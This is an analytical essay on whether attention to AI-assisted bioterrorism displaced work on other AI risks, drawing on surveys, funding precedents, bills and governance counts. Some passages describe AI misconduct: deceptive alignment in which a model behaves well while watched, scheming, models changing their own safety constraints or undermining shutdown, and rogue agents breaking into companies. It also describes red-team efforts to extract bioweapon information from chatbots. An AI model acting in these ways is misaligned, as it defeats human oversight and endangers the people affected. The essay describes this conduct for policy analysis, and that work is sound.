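# Did the focus on AI-assisted bioterrorism crowd out other AI risks?

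## The dispute and the background it needs

Biological misuse of AI, which the press usually calls AI-assisted bioterrorism, is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make or release a pathogen or toxin. Since 2023 it has been a leading example of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Politicians raise it in hearings, companies write it into their safety policies, and governments test new models for it. People who work on AI policy disagree about how this focus affected work on other risks. One side holds that biology took attention, testing effort and money that would otherwise have gone to other risks, an effect economists call crowding out. The other side holds that because people could picture the danger, governments and companies were persuaded to create things such as testing institutes and reporting rules, which later served for other risks as well and so would be a spillover.

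The answer matters to any foundation, ministry or company safety team that must divide a limited budget among AI risks, because expert opinion gives no obvious order of priority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading the others' anonymous reasons. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, the same as reckless competition between developers, and the concentration of power scored 3.47. Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 (more than a million deaths, for instance) at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for concentrated power and 17% for competition, with heavily overlapping margins of error. The study has no separate figure for biology, and its weapons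 category runs from malware to nuclear devices, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited the results in a column on AI leaders' fear of bioweapons.

A common rule in risk management, which Saeri and colleagues take from the ISO 31000 standard, is to spend on each risk in proportion to its expected harm. That works well enough if spending on one risk doesn't affect work on the others. But a dollar spent on biology effectively costs more than a dollar if it draws fifty cents' worth of effort away from another risk, and less if it pays for a testing laboratory that other researchers also use.

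### How biology became the leading example

AI-assisted bioterrorism gained much of its prominence in the second half of 2023. In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks (Kasperowicz 2023, *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*). A Belfer Center policy brief quotes him as saying that within two to three years AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical means for a large attack.

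Anthropic had by then hired Gryphon Scientific, whose biologists spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opened with Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, carrying a box of test tubes onto the White House grounds for a briefing. A chatbot had supplied the recipe for a possible pandemic, and the tubes held the ingredients.

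That autumn, President Biden's executive order on AI told federal agencies to assess how AI could raise or lower biological risks. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons". Some specialists were unconvinced from the start. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the Soviet and American weapons programmes, told Semafor that a model cannot replace the hands-on knowledge people acquire in a laboratory. The warning has persisted despite these doubts. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported that the heads of the three companies jointly took it to Congress in June 2026.

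### The four risks said to have lost out

Critics have named many neglected problems, from biased algorithms to military surveillance. Four carry most of the argument here.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that "rogue agents", AI programs that act on their own over many steps, broke into real companies in the summer of 2026. The outcome people fear most from misalignment is loss of control, in which nobody can still correct, limit or stop an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes this from misuse because the danger starts within the system itself rather than with a person outside it, although a system beyond control might also make weapons or cyberattacks easier.

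Structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, rather than from a single attacker or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) and thought that the usual division into misuse and accidents left it out. Their clearest case is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state that feared losing them would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive. This could lead to war even if no AI system fired a weapon, malfunctioned or was misused.

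Zwetsloot and Dafoe also look at the opposite direction, in which existing pressures make AI more dangerous. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit.

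Cyber risk is the use of AI to break into, damage or disable computer systems. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) notes that Anthropic's model Mythos can find vulnerabilities in most software. Attackers can exploit these flaws, and defenders can repair them. An expert in the article used the cyber case to explain the biological one, reversing the earlier comparison, and warned of a "Mythos" moment for biology.

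Chemical risk is the use of AI to help make or use a chemical weapon. Such a weapon can kill many people but does not spread from one victim to the next. Semafor mentioned in 2023 that scientists had already used AI to generate thousands of potentially lethal substances. Chemical risk is also the hardest of the four to separate from biology in the records, because companies and governments often put both under the heading CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Money spent on "CBRN" may or may not have gone almost entirely to pathogens.

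### Tests, frameworks and institutes

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other organisations, describes it alongside the alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A model might do so, for example, because it is pursuing goals its users did not intend, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) puts it. To assess the risk of biological misuse, testers mainly need to know what the model can do, since the attacker brings the intent. To assess the risk of misalignment, they also need to know what the model is inclined to do.

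In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described an ideal test of whether an AI model helps people make weapons. Capable people with no relevant training would try to produce a particular weapon, half of them with the AI model and half with only search engines and textbooks. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift". Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. Some have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism. More often, testers give the model a set of questions about biology or chemistry. This is cheap and quick, but answering the questions is much easier than advising someone through a whole weapons project.

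A low score on an easy test is therefore reassuring, although the model may do better with different prompts or extra tools. A high score doesn't show whether the model could help with actual bioterrorism, and it may come from answers in the model's training data.

DualChem is a recent question-set test that Scale AI built with the US government's testing institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its design. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. Roughly 30 leading models generally scored about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

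Test results matter most when somebody has promised to act on them. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes the capabilities that will trigger particular safeguards. Policy writers call the promise that named safeguards will be in place if a model has a named capability an "if-then commitment". Twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's, for example, sets a threshold where a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to obtain and use a CBRN weapon. As a model approaches such a threshold, the company must protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, and must make it harder for users to draw out the dangerous capability. Nine of the twelve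 policies include conditions for halting deployment.

METR found that these policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Only some companies covered deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well while people are watching. Companies revise their policies often. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.4.

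A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while the mandate of South Korea's institute also covers loss of control over AI.

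### Four claims that people run together

The claim that the focus on bioterrorism crowded out other risks has several possible meanings, and the people who make it are not all criticizing the same thing.

Some mean that biological misuse has received a larger share of the effort on AI risk than it deserves, which we can call the share claim. Hersman and Nelson (2026) make this claim in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, calling the field "overly focused" on a lone attacker with a virus. They welcome the work on pandemics but want more done about chemical weapons, explosives and attacks by states or organised groups. Mauroni makes a more sweeping version of the claim in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubting that such a remote threat merits much public money when a natural pandemic is far more likely.

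The crowding-out claim is that work on biology caused other risks to get less attention than they would otherwise have had. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained the reasoning to Politico in 2023 for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He said Congress gives a technology "one shot" and then stops paying attention. He worried that long-term AI dangers in general, which Politico treated as closely tied to biosecurity, would draw attention away from the harms of systems already in use. A spokesman for the think tank RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss both at the same time.

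The framing claim is that the biological case narrowed how people understand AI risk overall, and therefore which remedies they consider. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make this claim about CBRN weapons generally. They argue that the fixation led policymakers to two measures, limits on publishing model weights and rules that apply above a certain amount of computing. The 2023 executive order, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Neither measure deals with personal data inside commercial models, which Khlaaf and colleagues think could help armies choose targets. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* makes a related objection, that biology is a poor model for AI because it has an international weapons ban, decades of work on laboratory accidents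 and well-funded health systems to rely on.

The opposing institution claim is that the biological case helped to build institutes, rules and commitments that people now use against other risks. Karnofsky comes closest to making this claim. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, he applied the if-then format for commitments to a chemical and biological example, and presented voluntary commitments of this kind as a way to try out a possible framework for regulation. His version concerns the format of commitments, and others extend the argument to the safety institutes.

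The share claim can be true while the crowding-out claim is false. Suppose all other AI risks together receive $4 million a year, and a donor who cares only about pathogens adds $6 million for biology. Biology now has 60% of the total. Someone who thinks it merits 30% can fairly call that too much, but the other risks still have their $4 million, and the donor would never have given them the $6 million. The crowding-out claim can also be true while the share claim is false. If the other risks start with $10 million and a ministry moves $2 million of it to biology, the other risks have lost $2 million, but biology has only 20% of the total, less than the 30% that the same person thinks it merits.

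A count of grants or tests can support the share claim without supporting the crowding-out claim, because it does not show where the effort would have gone otherwise. The framing claim can be true even while every budget grows, if a misalignment team spends its new money on tests copied from biology. The institution claim may be true of one risk and the crowding-out claim of another, since cyber researchers could later use the institutes while structural risk never gets attention.

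## How work on one risk can displace or support work on another

To find out what the focus on biology cost other risks, someone has to estimate how much work on those risks there would have been without it. The displacement rate turns that comparison into a number:

displacement rate = (other work without the push − other work with the push) ÷ biology work the push added

At a displacement rate of 1, other risks lose one unit of effort for every unit the focus on AI-assisted bioterrorism adds to work on biological risks. At 0 they lose nothing, and at a negative rate they gain effort, which is called spillover.

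Suppose that all work on AI risk grows from 100 person-years to 200, with biology growing from 10 to 60 and everything else from 90 to 140. Suppose also that biology would have stayed at 10 without the push to work on it, so the push added 50 person-years. The displacement rate then depends on how much the other work would have grown without the push.

| Other work without the push | Other work with the push | Calculation | Displacement rate |
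|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 140 | (190 − 140) ÷ 50 | 1 |
| 140 | 140 | (140 − 140) ÷ 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 140 | (100 − 140) ÷ 50 | −0.8 |

In the first row, funders would have paid for 200 units anyway, and the push only changed how they divided those units. In the second, the extra 50 units came from people who would not have paid for any other work on AI risk. In the third, other work would hardly have grown without the push, which added 40 units to it, perhaps because a government hired a testing team for biology and then had the team run other tests too.

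Biology's share rises from 10% to 30% in all three cases, so one cannot tell from the shares which case occurred. Knowing that other work grew does not help either, because it grew by 50 units even where crowding out was complete. A single rate for all other risks can also hide a loss to one of them. If the push adds 20 units to work on cyber risk and removes 20 from work on misalignment, the overall rate is 0, but the rate for misalignment alone is 0.4.

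Some critics hold that talk of human extinction feeds hype and investment in AI, and so distracts from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reverses cause and effect, offering the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

### How biology could crowd out other work

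The simplest way for one risk to displace another is by taking up lawmakers' time. A committee hearing lasts a few hours, and a legislature passes only a few laws on any one technology. If lawmakers set aside a fixed amount of time for AI, other AI risks should come up less often as bioweapons come up more. This would not happen if lawmakers held more hearings on AI and took the time from another subject, such as farm policy, or if questions about bioweapons tended to lead to questions about loss of control.

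Budgets work the same way when a funder has fixed the total in advance. A testing team with $10 million for the year can't spend an extra million on pathogens without taking it from something else, so other projects should shrink, or grow less than they would have. This doesn't apply to money that could only have gone to biology, such as a grant from a donor who funds only biology. Budget requests and rejected proposals sometimes show whether money could have gone elsewhere, which spending totals alone can't show.

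Biology work can displace work on other AI risks by competing for specialists, even when every team's budget is growing. Few people know how to test an advanced AI model well, and training more people to do it takes time. If biology teams hire these specialists first, researchers will move from other risks to biology, and other teams will have vacancies they cannot fill. A biology team that mostly hires virologists displaces much less work on other risks, since few virologists would otherwise have studied misalignment.

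The first example can also shape later rules and tests. Officials who have a lone attacker in mind may require developers to test what a model can do but not what it is inclined to do. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how a similar effect can occur across a whole field. If researchers define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, projects on lesser or present harms automatically get a lower priority, and politicians mainly consult experts on catastrophe.

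If biology had this effect, we would expect later tests for other risks to keep features that make sense only for biology, and risks that don't fit the format to go untested. The explanation is wrong if testers used the format before they worried about biology, or if they soon wrote different tests for different risks.

### How biology could support other work

A safeguard against one risk may also protect against another. If a company secures its model's weights against theft by terrorists, it also secures them against criminals who want the model for cyberattacks. Where possible, agencies that prepare for CBRN threats and new diseases favour flexible technology that works against several threats, according to a budget plan from ASPR (2026), the US health department's office for emergency preparedness.

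A safeguard counts as spillover from work on biological risk only if it also helps against another risk and the company built it sooner or better because of that work. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing about an AI agent with aims of its own, so it isn't spillover to that risk. Securing model weights doesn't count either if the company would have done it anyway to keep them from competitors.

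An institution founded to address one risk can later work on others. A government that sets up a testing institute because it fears bioweapons can use the same computers, staff and agreements with developers to test whether AI models could aid cyberattacks. The institute should then go on to test for other risks with the same staff and access to models. If it never does, there was no spillover, and if the government had already planned the institute for other reasons, fear of bioweapons deserves little credit.

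Training partly relieves the shortage of specialists over time. Someone who spends two years learning to test models for biological misuse can later test them for sabotage, so hiring for biological misuse work could crowd out misalignment work in the first year but support it by the fifth. Career records would show whether people move between the two. If most stay in biology or leave the field, misalignment work won't recover what it lost early on.

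Political trust is the hardest of these effects to measure. A legislator who comes to trust experts on bioweapons, which are easy to picture, may listen when the same experts describe loss of control over AI. In that case, legislators who took up biological risks early should later support measures on other risks more often than similar colleagues who did not. But if no attack comes and legislators conclude that the experts exaggerated, they may dismiss the next warning.

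### Does attention to one danger reduce attention to others?

The idea that issues compete for a fixed amount of attention comes from research on news and public opinion. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) called this competition a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains attention only when others lose it. A network newscast then had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

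Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that worried Americans most between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. For each of 48 weeks, he counted stories on the front page of The New York Times and on three evening newscasts, and compared them with the percentage of people who called each issue the country's most important problem. With one competing issue, his model is:

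change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the percentage of people most concerned about the issue, and M is the amount of news about it. Q and N are the same quantities for the competing issue. All four are from the week before. The first term represents people who switch from the competing issue because of the news, and the second represents people who switch away. The constants b and c measure how strong each effect is.

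News about the deficit reduced concern about the war, and vice versa. But news about either issue increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to reduce concern about the other two issues, though the effect was not statistically significant. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant.

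*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) later analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that competition prevailed throughout. Both studies deal with whole national problems, so they are better evidence on whether AI competes with the economy for attention than on whether biological risk competes with misalignment. A study that Zhu cites may be more relevant. It found that news coverage of AIDS, cancer or sexually transmitted diseases either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it.

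Psychologists have a related hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that people who start to worry about one threat worry less about others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues tested this in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021) by surveying the same 1,858 UK residents before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale.

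Attention to climate change did fall. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of the British tweets the researchers collected from the year before the pandemic, but in only 0.064% of those from March to August 2020. Tweets with the word "covid" made up about 1.5% of the later total, far too few to account for the drop by enlarging the total. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less.

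A senator could likewise stay just as worried about misalignment and never ask about it in a hearing. But COVID-19 was a far bigger shock than any warning about AI and bioweapons, so these studies can't show that a few speeches and news stories would have the same effect.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on only one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much impact they would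 have.

Headlines about existential threats from AI raised participants' ratings of its capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant.

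This counts against the idea that hearing about one AI danger makes people care less about another, although Hoes and Gilardi did not test biological risks separately. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a committee chair has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

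### The biodefence dispute of 2005

The closest precedent for the argument over money is the growth in US biodefence funding after the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone sent spores through the mail and five people died. Over the next three years, annual funding for biodefence research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), grew from $42 million to $1.6 billion.

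Early in 2005, 758 microbiologists signed *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, a protest to the director of the NIH by Altman, Bassler and colleagues. It compared grants from 1996–2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned likely bioweapons agents had risen from 33 to 497. Grants on other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27%, from 627 to 457, and grants on harmless model microbes by 41%, from 490 to 289. The signatories said this diverted money from research that mattered more to public health.

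NIAID responded with a Q&A, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), which included its own figures by fiscal year. The 2005 figures are the approved budget and an estimate of grants.

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Other NIAID budget | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefence project grants | 82 | 491 | 887 |
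| Other project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |

NIAID objected that the signatories' second period was eight months shorter than the first, but this explains only part of the fall. By the signatories' count, grants per year still fell by about 16% for other disease-causing microbes and 32% for model microbes. A more serious objection was that they had counted grants from only four review panels, when about 30 were reviewing applications in the field by 2004, so grants could have moved to other panels.

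Biodefence money had also taken over paying for research on anthrax and plague, which freed general microbiology money for other grants. It also helped pay for work on tuberculosis and salmonella, which the signatories themselves had listed as important to public health.

NIAID's main argument was that the administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion on biodefence research and would have given the money to another department if the NIH had not received it. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, made the same argument to reporters, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. If he was right, the displacement rate for that money was about 0.

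The budget figures at least make it very unlikely that each extra dollar for biodefence took a full dollar from other NIAID research. Biodefence funding grew by $1,625 million between 2000 and 2005. If all of that had come out of other NIAID research, that research would otherwise have grown by 145%, while the NIH budget outside biodefence grew by only 50%. Had other NIAID research also grown by 50%, it would have reached about $2,623 million, slightly less than it actually got. This comparison would miss any harm biodefence did to the NIH budget as a whole.

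The signatories have a better case when grants are counted. Between 2003 and 2005, biodefence grants rose by 396 while other project grants fell by 198. If the other grants would have held steady without biodefence, one was displaced for every two biodefence grants added. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant when its budget had nearly stopped growing, and spending on those grants did rise, from $1,483 million to $1,622 million. The trouble in basic research had other explanations too. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists also criticised its priorities that March but avoided putting the same blame on biodefence.

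In one case, NIAID took money from other research to pay for a new anthrax vaccine. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that the White House told the institute to obtain 25 million doses and agreed to add $250 million to its budget. Congress removed the money because it did not want the NIH to buy medicines, but NIAID still had to obtain the vaccine.

Fauci had to find $233 million over two years. He took half of the first year's cost from biodefence and half from other research, including AIDS, and planned to take all of the second year's cost from biodefence. To save the money, NIAID cut six months from grants that were due to run for four or five years. If the cost was split evenly between the two years, other research lost about $58 million, or 2.4% of its 2003 budget.

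Fauci's argument about the $1.5 billion applies only partly to AI. A single government had decided to spend that money on biodefence, whereas money for AI risk comes from companies, foundations and several governments, so his argument may hold for some funders and not others. The vaccine episode applies more directly. If a government orders a safety institute to test for biological misuse but gives it no money for this, the institute has to take staff time from its other tests.

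### What aid for HIV did to other health care

Aid programmes offer a larger test of what happens to staff and facilities. The United States has spent more than $100 billion on PEPFAR, its programme against HIV in poorer countries, and critics feared that it would draw health workers away from other care. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) compared 90 countries that received the aid with 67 that received little or none. It took the change in health in the recipient countries since the programme began in 2004 and subtracted the change in the comparison group.

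Researchers' main estimate is that PEPFAR lowered child deaths by about 27 per 1,000 births and raised measles vaccination by about 7 percentage points. They found no harm on any of the seven health measures they studied. They could not isolate the cause of the gains, but they cite evidence that clinicians whose salaries PEPFAR pays in full spend 30–40% of their time on general primary care.

Better health doesn't prove that other programmes kept their funding. Gaumer and colleagues mention an earlier study in which more HIV funding was associated with less malaria funding, and both findings could be right. The staffing result also depends on skills that transfer easily. A nurse in an HIV clinic can also vaccinate children, but a virologist on a biology team can't easily switch to testing a model for deception, though an engineer who builds the testing software probably could.

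The same research gives a reason to be careful with complaints from people in the field. Many respondents in *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*, a study of several African countries, believed that HIV had crowded out other health priorities, but the spending figures did not confirm it. Resentment was strongest in Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ghana, where spending on HIV was lowest relative to health spending. Congo's health budget was already very small, and managers there struggled to pay for their own programmes regardless of how much money went to HIV.

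## What legislators and officials attended to, and the case of structural risk

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in the Senate offices drafting AI law, "potentially boxing out other worries". The foundation got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the three senators leading on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

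### What the critics thought was losing out

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Civil-society groups had held their own Capitol Hill briefing that September to draw attention to civil rights. Nobody in the article complained that the focus on bioweapons had drawn attention away from misalignment. Venkatasubramanian, who made the "one shot" argument about Congress, mocked the fear that AI would take over the world, and the critics treated bioweapons and AI takeover as part of the same distraction.

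If anything, the article suggests that attention to biological risks did not displace attention to misalignment, because the same foundation was promoting both. In spring 2023, the foundation gave RAND one grant to study advanced AI and another to study biosecurity.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, did not select fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct them to particular offices. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said it valued ideological diversity. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said many of the people it funded to work on AI policy did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Senator Todd Young's office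 said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy and was mostly helping Young with his work on a national commission on biotechnology.

These replies mainly concern motives and don't settle what the Senate offices would have done without the fellows. Supporters and critics both told Politico that the network had grown because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise. If an office would otherwise have had no AI adviser, its fellow did not take a privacy expert's job. The senator might still have spent less time on privacy after hearing from the fellow, but Politico identified no bill on bias or privacy that an office had dropped or delayed.

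The article reports that in September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND warned a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### The risks that US bills covered

Seven months later, Romney and fellow senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats but left out loss of control. It would have required developers of the largest models to tell the government when they were building one, add safeguards against those four threats and get a licence before releasing it. The senators' follow-up bill of December 2024, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, again concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. It lapsed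 two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, addressed loss of control. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. It defines loss-of-control scenarios to include a system pursuing goals its designers did not intend, changing its own safety constraints, or undermining people's efforts to oversee it or shut it down. The bill also covers "scheming", in which a system hides its aims or abilities from the people supervising it.

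Other bills from the period dealt with harms much closer to those Raji had listed.

| Date | Measure | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Romney and Reed's framework | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act (signed into law) | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones |
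| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, critical infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| October 2025 | GUARD Act | Companion chatbots used by children |
| November 2025 | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Job losses |
| February 2026 | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Sale of synthetic DNA and RNA to dangerous customers |

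This record is evidence against the idea that Congress would act once on AI and then lose interest. One senator, Hawley, co-sponsored the bills on loss of control, children's chatbots and job losses within six weeks. The only measure in the table that became law by the end of 2025 dealt with a harm people were already suffering. But introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one, and these are only a few of the many AI bills from those years. They show that biology did not keep other subjects off the agenda, but not how much time each subject received.

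The two main proposals also show that a focus on biology did not lead every senator to address the same risks. Romney's group kept to weapons and cyberattacks, while Hawley and Blumenthal also addressed loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal had led the subcommittee that heard Dario Amodei warn about biological attacks in July 2023. The interest in loss of control in their later bill could have come from that warning, or from two other witnesses at the hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were known for warning about loss of control. The senators would perhaps have taken up the subject even if Amodei had never mentioned biology.

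### What a thousand governance documents cover

A few prominent bills are weak evidence of which risks the government as a whole focused on. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to measure this by sorting laws, bills, standards and agency documents by the AI risks they cover. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes the project's expansion to more than 1,000 documents. CSET was one of the think tanks in the Politico story and got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

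The researchers used a language model because there were too many documents for people to read closely. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents in a pilot, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. For each of 24 risks, the model scored each document 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it described measures against the risk in some detail.

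Across the whole collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most widely covered risks included security flaws in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm. "Governance failure" also scored near the top, but the initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model did not interpret that category reliably enough for the result to be used.

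*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 684 US federal documents, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Its counts for the most relevant risks follow.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Reckless competition between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
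| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 |

The count for weapons is uncertain because an appendix swaps the descriptions of two categories. The row labelled weapons has 112 documents, but the description of weapons appears in the row labelled fraud, which has 160. By either count, more documents mention privacy than weapons, which counts against the argument that fear of catastrophe pushed privacy aside. Fewer documents mention discrimination than weapons, and far fewer mention jobs.

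Misalignment appears in about a quarter to a third as many documents as weapons do. That probably understates the attention it received, since the category for dangerous capabilities also includes deception and self-replication by misaligned systems. Officials have also gone into less detail on misalignment. About 40% of the documents that mention weapons describe measures against them in detail, compared with 26% of those that mention misalignment and 5% of those that mention the concentration of power.

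The figures give some support to the claim that weapons receive more than their share of attention. At least five times as many federal documents mention weapons as mention the concentration of power, but in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, the concentration of power scored almost as high for severity as weapons and cyberattacks. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, both were also among five risks for which experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% even with better safeguards.

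These figures don't show that biology caused the difference. The weapons category ranges from malware to nuclear bombs, and Hung and colleagues give a single total for the six years, so we can't tell whether other risks received less attention after the warnings of 2023. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. General laws on matters such as banking are missing, and secret national security documents may also be missing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tended to label documents as covering risks when they only used the language of governance.

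### Countries that have no leading AI developer

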